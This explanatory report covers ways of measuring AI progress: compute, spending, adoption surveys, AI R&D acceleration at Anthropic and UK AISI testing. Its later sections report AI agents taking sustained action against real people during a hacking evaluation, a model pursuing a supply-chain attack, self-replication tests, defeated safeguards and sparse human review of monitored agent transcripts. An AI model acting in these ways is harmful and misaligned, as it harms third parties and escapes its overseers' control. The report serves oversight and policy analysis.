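The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This run would use about 120 times that, and the site would pass the threshold in under 18 hours. The calculation gives an upper limit on what Google could do there but doesn't show what it did. The site contains four kinds of Google chip, which would be awkward to combine in one run, and many of the chips may be used to answer users' questions instead.

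Models above the EU threshold will also become less exceptional. Epoch AI projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030.

If a developer publishes the design of its model, outsiders can count the operations instead. For most language models, the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and another four to learn from it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

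DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same 8-bit peak speed as the H100. At the usual 30–50% utilisation, the first method gives between 6 × 10^24 and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about two to three times too high. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours could have estimated that V3 was almost exactly at the threshold.

The error is much larger for secretive developers. Epoch AI's 90% range is a factor of three either way for its best compute estimates and a factor of 31 either way for its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's. At a factor of 31, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a range of 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, which is too wide to show whether a model is over the EU threshold. Epoch also estimates some models' compute from their benchmark scores. It excludes those estimates from studies of how compute affects scores, because including them would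 be circular.

### DeepSeek and GPT-5

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model, and news reports said it had cost less than $6 million. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss for any company until then. Many investors had concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought.

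The cost figure was accurate, but it covered only the final training run for V3, the model from which DeepSeek later made R1. DeepSeek had multiplied V3's 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The V3 technical report stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of the further training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

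Many commentators compared the $5.6 million, which was for one training run, with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. It is fairer to compare it with the cost of another run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's run was still several times cheaper, but some of that saving was to be expected after most of a year of progress in training methods. A government that had read the cost figure correctly would have learned that a Chinese company was close behind the leaders, which was important, and that training costs were falling roughly as before.

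Until 2025, each major GPT model had used far more training compute than the last, so compute looked like a good proxy for capability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was much better at mathematics and programming. Ranking the two models by compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI had apparently started from a smaller model and put more compute into reinforcement learning, which was improving models quickly at the time.

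Compute still matters despite these two cases. Developers with more of it can run more experiments and serve more users, and OpenAI could later scale up its new method. But a compute estimate is a better guide to what a developer could try than to how two finished models rank.

### Capital spending and revenue

The largest chip buyers increased their capital spending in 2026, with no sign that cheap training had reduced their need for chips. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In January the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they had raised that to $720–740 billion.

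Epoch AI assumes that a gigawatt of AI computing equipment costs $38 billion, including the building. At that price, $210 billion would pay for about 5.5 gigawatts, or 23 sites the size of the one in Omaha. The true number must be lower, because the companies also spend some of that money on warehouses and ordinary cloud servers.

Estimates of spending growth differ between sources. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites Financial Times figures showing that the same four companies' spending rose from $113 billion to $207 billion, or 83%. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and reports that spending more than doubled, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion. Five companies can't have spent less in 2025 than four of them did, so the two counts must define spending differently, probably in how they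 treat leased equipment. It is safest to calculate growth from figures in the same count.

Spending can also change for practical reasons. Fitzgerald notes that in October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Someone who saw only the lower number might have thought Microsoft was losing interest in AI.

Spending on AI indicates how much companies expect to earn from it, and revenue measures what customers already pay. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% in the third quarter, to $46 billion, but that figure includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI. Finance.ua reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent about $45 billion more cash than their businesses brought in during the same quarter, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers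 expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months.

AI developers often report annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than its sales over the past year. If a company sells $1 billion in January and grows by 10% a month, it sells $21 billion over the year, but its annualised revenue in December is $34 billion. Both numbers are correct, but comparing this company's annualised revenue with another's annual sales would exaggerate the first by 60%.

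### The price of a finished task

Developers charge for their models by the token. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token of models that reach a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The speed of this fall shows how quickly a capability spreads from frontier models to cheap ones that almost anyone can use.

But a buyer pays for finished work, and models differ greatly in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. If the buyer repeats a task until it succeeds, the average cost is:

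cost per finished task = (tokens × price per token + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose an office compares two models for summarising contracts, and an employee spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Price per attempt | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
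| Cost per finished task, without checking | $0.60 | $0.67 |
| Cost per finished task, with checking | $10.60 | $6.22 |

The second model costs ten times as much per token as the first, but about the same per finished task without checking and 41% less with checking. The office would choose the wrong model if it compared only prices per token.

### Asking businesses whether they use AI

The main official figure on AI use in the United States comes from a Census Bureau survey sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions" instead. The share answering yes rose from just under 10% in September to 17.3% in the first survey with the new question.

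The bureau had good reasons to change the question. In interviews quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, some owners said the old question did not apply to them because they didn't think of themselves as producing goods or services. Others answered no and then mentioned that they used AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp, a business payments company, had argued for almost a year that the official figure was too low, and it estimated adoption at 46.6% in December 2025 from its customers' spending records. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and many may be unusually keen on new software.

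Answers to the better question can't be compared directly with answers to the old one. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the old data that seemed to show large companies using less AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated that chart a year later. About 12% of companies with at least 250 employees had answered yes to the old question. Under the new wording, about 30% did so by February 2026 and about 40% by October. Only the rise from 30% to 40% is evidence of growth, because both figures come from the same question.

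No simple conversion can join the two series, because the new wording affected industries differently. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found that when the question changed, measured adoption rose by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services. A factory that used AI only in its accounts department had probably answered no to the old question.

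Under the new wording, adoption rose steadily to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The wording changed again on 19 October, after a presidential order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey now uses that term, with a note that it used to be called AI. In the next results, the share answering yes fell to 24.2% and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

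No one has shown that the new name caused the jump, but the jump makes the trend hard to interpret. The share of businesses saying yes fell that fortnight if "don't know" answers are counted, but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% among businesses that gave a definite answer.

Who counts matters as much as the wording. Imagine nine firms with ten employees each and one firm with 910, and only the large one uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. Surveys from late 2025 show the same kind of gap:

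| What the survey counted | Share |
| --- | --- |
| US firms that used AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% |
| US labour force at firms that had adopted AI, according to executives | 78% |

The second figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The others come from Allen, who thinks differences in who is surveyed and how firms are weighted explain most of the spread. Weighting alone explains less than he implies, since it moves the Census figure by only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. Executives may simply be more willing to say their company uses AI, a bias he also mentions.

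An even less typical sample gives an even higher number. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents used AI in a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had attended the company's programme for small businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that less than 20% of firms with up to four employees used AI in spring 2026.

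All of these surveys count a firm that tried a chatbot once the same as a firm that depends on one. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A labour ministry would probably learn more from hours of use and effects on output than from another adoption rate.

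### Which measures lead and which lag

Data centres give the longest warning. They take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The very largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Adoption surveys give the least warning, since businesses need time to find a use for a model after its release.

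| Measure | Timing relative to a new capability |
| --- | --- |
| Permits and construction | Leads, often by one to three years |
| Capital spending | Leads, by months for chips and longer for buildings |
| Training compute of a particular model | Leads in principle, but outsiders usually estimate it after release |
| Price per finished task | Moves at about the same time, once the model is on sale |
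| Revenue | Lags |
| Adoption surveys | Lags, often by a year or more |
| Effects on productivity and jobs | Lags furthest |

The measures that give the earliest signs of progress are also the least specific, as with the data centre in the hacking example. Plans can also change. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, so anyone relying on the original plans would have expected that capacity too soon.

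Revenue comes from models that have already been released, so it trails AI progress, but it also helps pay for the next data centres. A sharp fall in revenue could therefore be an early sign that computing power will grow more slowly a year or two later.

### A buyer's own tests

A company that buys AI needs to know only whether a model can do the company's own work, so it can use a more specific test than any of these measures. It can collect tasks its staff have recently finished, along with the results, and keep them off the internet so that developers can't train on them. Staff can then give each new model the same tasks and instructions and record the cost and error rate. They should also record the kind of error, since an invented invoice number does more harm than a clumsy sentence.

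The set of tasks has to be fairly large. If a model succeeds at 40 of 50 tasks, its true success rate could easily be 11 points higher or lower than 80%, so a new model that succeeds at 43 may not be any better. With 200 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 5.5 points. Staff can also learn more from a small set by checking which tasks changed from failure to success.

Harvey, which builds software for lawyers on top of other companies' models, introduced a test of this kind, BigLaw Bench, in 2024. Its tasks are based on work that lawyers bill to clients, and graders deduct points for errors such as invented facts. Harvey had relied on OpenAI's models. In May 2025 it reported that seven models, three of them from other developers, did better on the test than the whole system it had originally tested less than a year before, and it added models from Anthropic and Google to its product.

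Harvey's scores partly advertise its product, but the company also published weaknesses of the models it was adding. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at drafting legal documents but struggled to prepare oral arguments, partly because it did not fully understand the rules on hearsay. OpenAI's o3 prepared oral arguments well. An average score would not have shown that a firm that mostly drafts contracts needed a different model from one that mostly goes to trial.

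## How AI companies measure their own acceleration

AI developers also use new models in their own work, including to build the next model. Analysts want to know how much this AI research automation speeds up progress, because the effect could compound, with each better model accelerating the research that produces the next.

In the hacking example, the team expected models to go from eight hours to the 40-hour threshold in seven months, by August. If AI doubled the pace of research in January, the same step would take three and a half months, and the models would cross the threshold in April. The team could not have seen this in its data, because it took both measurements before the change.

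In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outside observers and policymakers have difficulty judging how fast progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the companies.

### What a company could count

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed more than a dozen metrics that companies could track. They recommend using several at once, because no single metric follows automation closely. The main ones for judging how far automation has gone are these:

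| Metric | What it measures | Why it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research tests | How well models do on set research tasks | Tests saturate, and most cover programming rather than choosing ideas |
| Staff surveys | How much staff think AI helps them | People misjudge their own speed |
| Randomised trials | How people and AI compare on the same work | Trials are slow, and some people refuse to work without AI |
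| Researcher time | How staff divide their hours between kinds of work | A change in tasks need not mean more output |
| Headcount | How many researchers the company employs | A growing company may hire more people while automating |
| Distribution of compute | How the company divides its computing power | The figures are commercially sensitive, and a new training run changes them too |
| Capital share | How much research spending goes on capital such as computers rather than people | The share also rises when a company simply buys more chips |

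Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers, so its capital share is 80%. If it doubles its computing budget, the share rises to 89%, even if the researchers work as before. A rising capital share is better evidence of automation if researchers' hours also shift from writing code to checking it.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track how automation affects safety. They suggest comparing how much safety teams gain from automation with how much the teams making models more capable gain, since safety is harder to measure and may be harder to speed up. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while staff find more defects in AI-written work, the gap is probably growing.

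Chan and colleagues recommend that governments use confidential reporting and perhaps publish the figures only as totals for the whole industry. Outsiders could begin with headcount and the distribution of compute, which they can estimate from public sources.

### Tests and staff surveys

Tests are the easiest of these metrics to repeat, but Anthropic's are nearly saturated, meaning that its models score almost too high for the tests to measure further progress. In November 2025, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's description of the model's tests and risks) described all its AI research tests as close to saturation. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher quoted in *wunan's shortform*, objected that Anthropic offered very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August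 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Passing a test doesn't mean the work is usable either. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

With the tests saturated, staff opinion carries more weight. Staff at Anthropic have reported rapidly growing gains:

| Who answered, or which model they used | Reported gain |
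| --- | --- |
| 132 engineers, August 2025 | 1.5 times |
| Heavy users of Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| Staff using Mythos | 4 times |
| Staff using Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| Staff using the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |

The first figure comes from かわさき's *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*, and the last two come from The Indian Express. The rows don't form a consistent series because Anthropic asked different groups in different ways. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system.

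It is also unclear what respondents mean by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the phrase literally, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

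A researcher can honestly report a huge speedup on some tasks but have a much smaller one overall. Suppose coding takes half of an eight-hour day and AI makes it 12 times faster. The four hours of coding shrink to 20 minutes, but the other four hours remain, so the researcher works only 1.85 times as fast overall. If AI speeds up 80% of the day by the same factor, the researcher works 3.75 times as fast. This rule, known as Amdahl's law, also means that each further task a company automates adds more speed than the one before.

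Completing more tasks also doesn't add proportionally more value. In the August 2025 survey, 27% of the work Claude helped with would not otherwise have been done, and it often consisted of minor improvements. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those figures.

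Counting code doesn't rely on people's opinions, but someone still has to estimate how much research the code represents. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

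The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In a common textbook formula, total output grows by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times the code therefore doubles output if coding is a third of the work (8^(1/3) = 2), but raises it by only about half if coding is a fifth. Kwa also assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs for the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

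### METR's developer trials

A randomised trial can show whether people are right about their own speed. In 2025 METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They could use any AI tool, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

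IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a trial in which developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Nate Rush, who worked on the study, told IBM that the study could not explain this gap. Quentin Anthony, a participant, suggested that people keep asking the AI for a complete solution because that is more fun than working through the problem. He also blamed distraction by social media.

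The slowdown is probably out of date. The models were much weaker than today's, and the developers knew their code so well that they had little to learn from an AI. The misjudgement matters more for interpreting surveys, because experienced professionals doing familiar work were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. That doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are wrong by a similar amount, but polls of them are weak evidence without some other check.

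METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but said in February 2026 that the new data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Suppose five of ten developers would save half their time with AI and the other five would save nothing. If the first five refused, the trial would show no gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task had taken.

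METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than before, but it based this on conversations with participants. A fair trial would be even harder to run at an AI company, because some researchers would have to give up tools their colleagues use all day.

### Automation levels and agent workdays

Anthropic also measures how work is divided between people and AI, using a scale of six automation levels. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the scale. At AL0, AI does none of the work, and its part grows with each level. At AL3, called "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4, "AI leads" and people supervise. At AL5, AI is fully autonomous.

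Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research was at AL3 or above by August 2026. Claude led 26% of it, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overrates AI contributions would raise the index.

The index also doesn't show how much faster research has become. Suppose Anthropic's staff did 100 units of work in February, nearly all of it led by people. If they still do those 100 units, and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude's share is 26%. Research output has grown by at most 35%, and by less if the new projects are minor. If Claude instead took over work that had been delaying other research, output could have grown much more with the same 26% share.

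The index has risen quickly. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the two published figures allow different dates, depending on the curve used. If the February share was 1%, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve like the one in Epoch's formula reaches it in October 2026.

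OpenAI instead measures its agents' effort. In November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If a workday is eight hours, that is about two agents running around the clock for each researcher. The figure doesn't measure results, and OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that would take a person more than two hours.

The time agents spend running can be a particularly poor guide to how much work they do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, but it reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, so a count of open sessions would overstate the work about fivefold. These figures also can't be used to compare the two companies, because one is a share of research (26%) and the other is a number of workdays (5.7).

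### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic uses this kind of evidence in its risk reports to argue that its models are not yet dangerous. In its February 2026 report, the company judged that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

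Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the work. METR kept this objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

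METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic was less confident. It said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, though METR thought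 the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could make that comparison because Anthropic had given it much more access. A small METR team studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November.

METR's team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and historical data on training methods and computing power. It also saw figures on headcount, code, spending on AI agents, and which staff were responsible for which advances. It interviewed about 15 key employees, within a scope agreed beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In effect, Anthropic showed METR most of the metrics in Chan and colleagues' list. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's access to Anthropic's systems and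 unreleased models was restricted. METR relied on Anthropic's staff to collect the data, and in a few cases they withheld information as too sensitive.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's progress on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make almost two years of its earlier progress in one year.

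Several other ranges for the acceleration are in circulation because they cover different kinds of uncertainty:

| Range | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | Statistical error in the estimate of 1.9 |
| 1.3 to 3 times | METR's overall judgement of where the true figure could lie |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Results from different ways of analysing the benchmarks |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The range of 1.3 to 3 times is the best one for an official to use because it allows for more than statistical error.

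Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

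METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An outsider tracking Anthropic's computing power with the methods in the previous section would therefore have missed the acceleration.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.18, so the additional AI use makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The full effect of AI is somewhat larger, because Anthropic's researchers already used it before October 2025.

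That is far below the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. People told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers rather than working alone, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more common.

METR also looked for anything that might stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no major obstacle, but was not confident because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

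### How far to trust the estimate

Most of the evidence for these conclusions is secret. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

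McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued in the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. This is a real drawback, and Charnock and colleagues concede it in their case for more disclosure. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

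Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the parts they can't see. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic invited the review while preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress might appeal to investors. But the company's August report had underestimated the acceleration, so Anthropic does not seem to have been exaggerating to impress them.

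The published part of the evidence also has weaknesses. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate improvement on work that needs judgement. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. That drop would be consistent with Anthropic partly catching up, but it could also mean that Anthropic gets more out of AI than its competitors do.

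Sceptics had reasonable grounds to doubt an acceleration before the review. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one might be starting at Anthropic but that it was too early to tell. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But six weeks before the review, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Opus 5.5.

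The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, since a direct count of benchmark progress supports it and every range in the table lies above 1. METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration is harder to assess, because the 80% figure depends much more on redacted material and interviews. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that material. The review covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up similarly.

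### A common standard for reporting

Pistillo and colleagues want every frontier company to report on automation in the same way. Companies now choose what to disclose, when to disclose it and which units to use. They propose that a task force at CAISSI quickly write a minimum standard. Companies would then report directly to the government, include the information in the safety reports that existing or proposed laws require, or do both.

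The proposed measures focus on who reviews AI agents' work and who makes decisions. Measuring who does the work has become less informative. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged in November 2026, so that share can barely rise further, like the score on a saturated benchmark.

People already review few transcripts of AI agents' work. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's disclosures that the company escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' transcripts for review.

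These fractions don't show that oversight is failing, because most transcripts are probably harmless and the monitors may catch most of the rest. To find out how much the monitors miss, a company would have to check a random sample of the transcripts they had not flagged. Still, a regulator that saw the fraction fall from one quarter to the next would know the company was relying more on AI to supervise AI.

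People still make the largest decisions. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish setting the direction of research from authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. They see early signs of change in how research direction is set, since AI agents in one Anthropic project designed every experiment while people set only the overall direction. They want governments to know before companies also let AI authorise costly or irreversible steps.

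## What governments test and what companies must report

METR was able to examine Anthropic from the inside because Anthropic invited it. Governments can make similar agreements and test models themselves, or pass laws that require developers to report what they know. Tests and reports reveal different things. In the hacking example, a test in January would give the government its own evidence that the model could do eight-hour break-ins, but it would not reveal that someone copied the model from the company's servers in February. A reporting law could reveal the theft, but the government would then depend on the company to notice it and describe it honestly.

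### How the UK tests unreleased models

AISI has no regulatory powers, so developers give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems and describes how AISI uses that access.

The quickest tests are sets of questions and hacking puzzles that a computer marks. Longer written tasks, such as planning a laboratory experiment, test whether a model can apply what it knows. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are computer networks that imitate a real target, and lets the model try to break in step by step. Experts test the model's safeguards by trying to make it answer requests it should refuse. In the slowest studies, AISI compares people who can use an AI model with people who have only the internet.

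Those comparisons come closest to measuring what a government wants to know, which is how much a model helps someone who could not do the work alone. In one of them, non-experts wrote protocols for a difficult virology procedure. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have.

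The results also depend on how much effort the testers put in. When AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. In 2026 it also found that letting models use more computing power per task changes both their measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

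Testing dangerous models is itself risky. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people install. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. Any government that wants to test such models needs containment about as good as the developer's, so it must budget for more than a few researchers and some computing time.

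### What AISI found

The December report showed fast progress in every field that AISI tested:

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% better than the experts |
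| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Expert time needed to defeat a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The biology experts scored only 38%, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. The self-replication tests covered skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power. Models were good at getting money and computers but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI had seen no model try to replicate itself without being told to.

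The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is encouraging, but it applies to one pair of models and one kind of misuse. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. More capable models were not much harder to break, since differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness. Robustness depended instead on how much effort the developer had put into its defences.

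The report does not identify the developer whose model failed in ten minutes. AISI chose to describe trends rather than compare developers, and it withheld details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers would therefore learn little from the report. AISI probably avoids comparisons partly because its access is voluntary, and a developer might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if it could be ranked badly in public.

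### How AISI's estimate of cyber progress changed

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, using METR's method but with its own tasks and with experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. The 50% horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. From this, AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months, which it called an upper bound, meaning ability was growing at least that fast.

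AISI later shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. In May 2026 it reported that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. In the hacking example, models would take about 19 months to get from eight hours to the 40-hour threshold at the first rate and 11 months at the second, so a ministry that had planned with the first figure would have eight fewer months to do its work. If models keep exceeding the trend, they will reach the threshold in less than 11 months.

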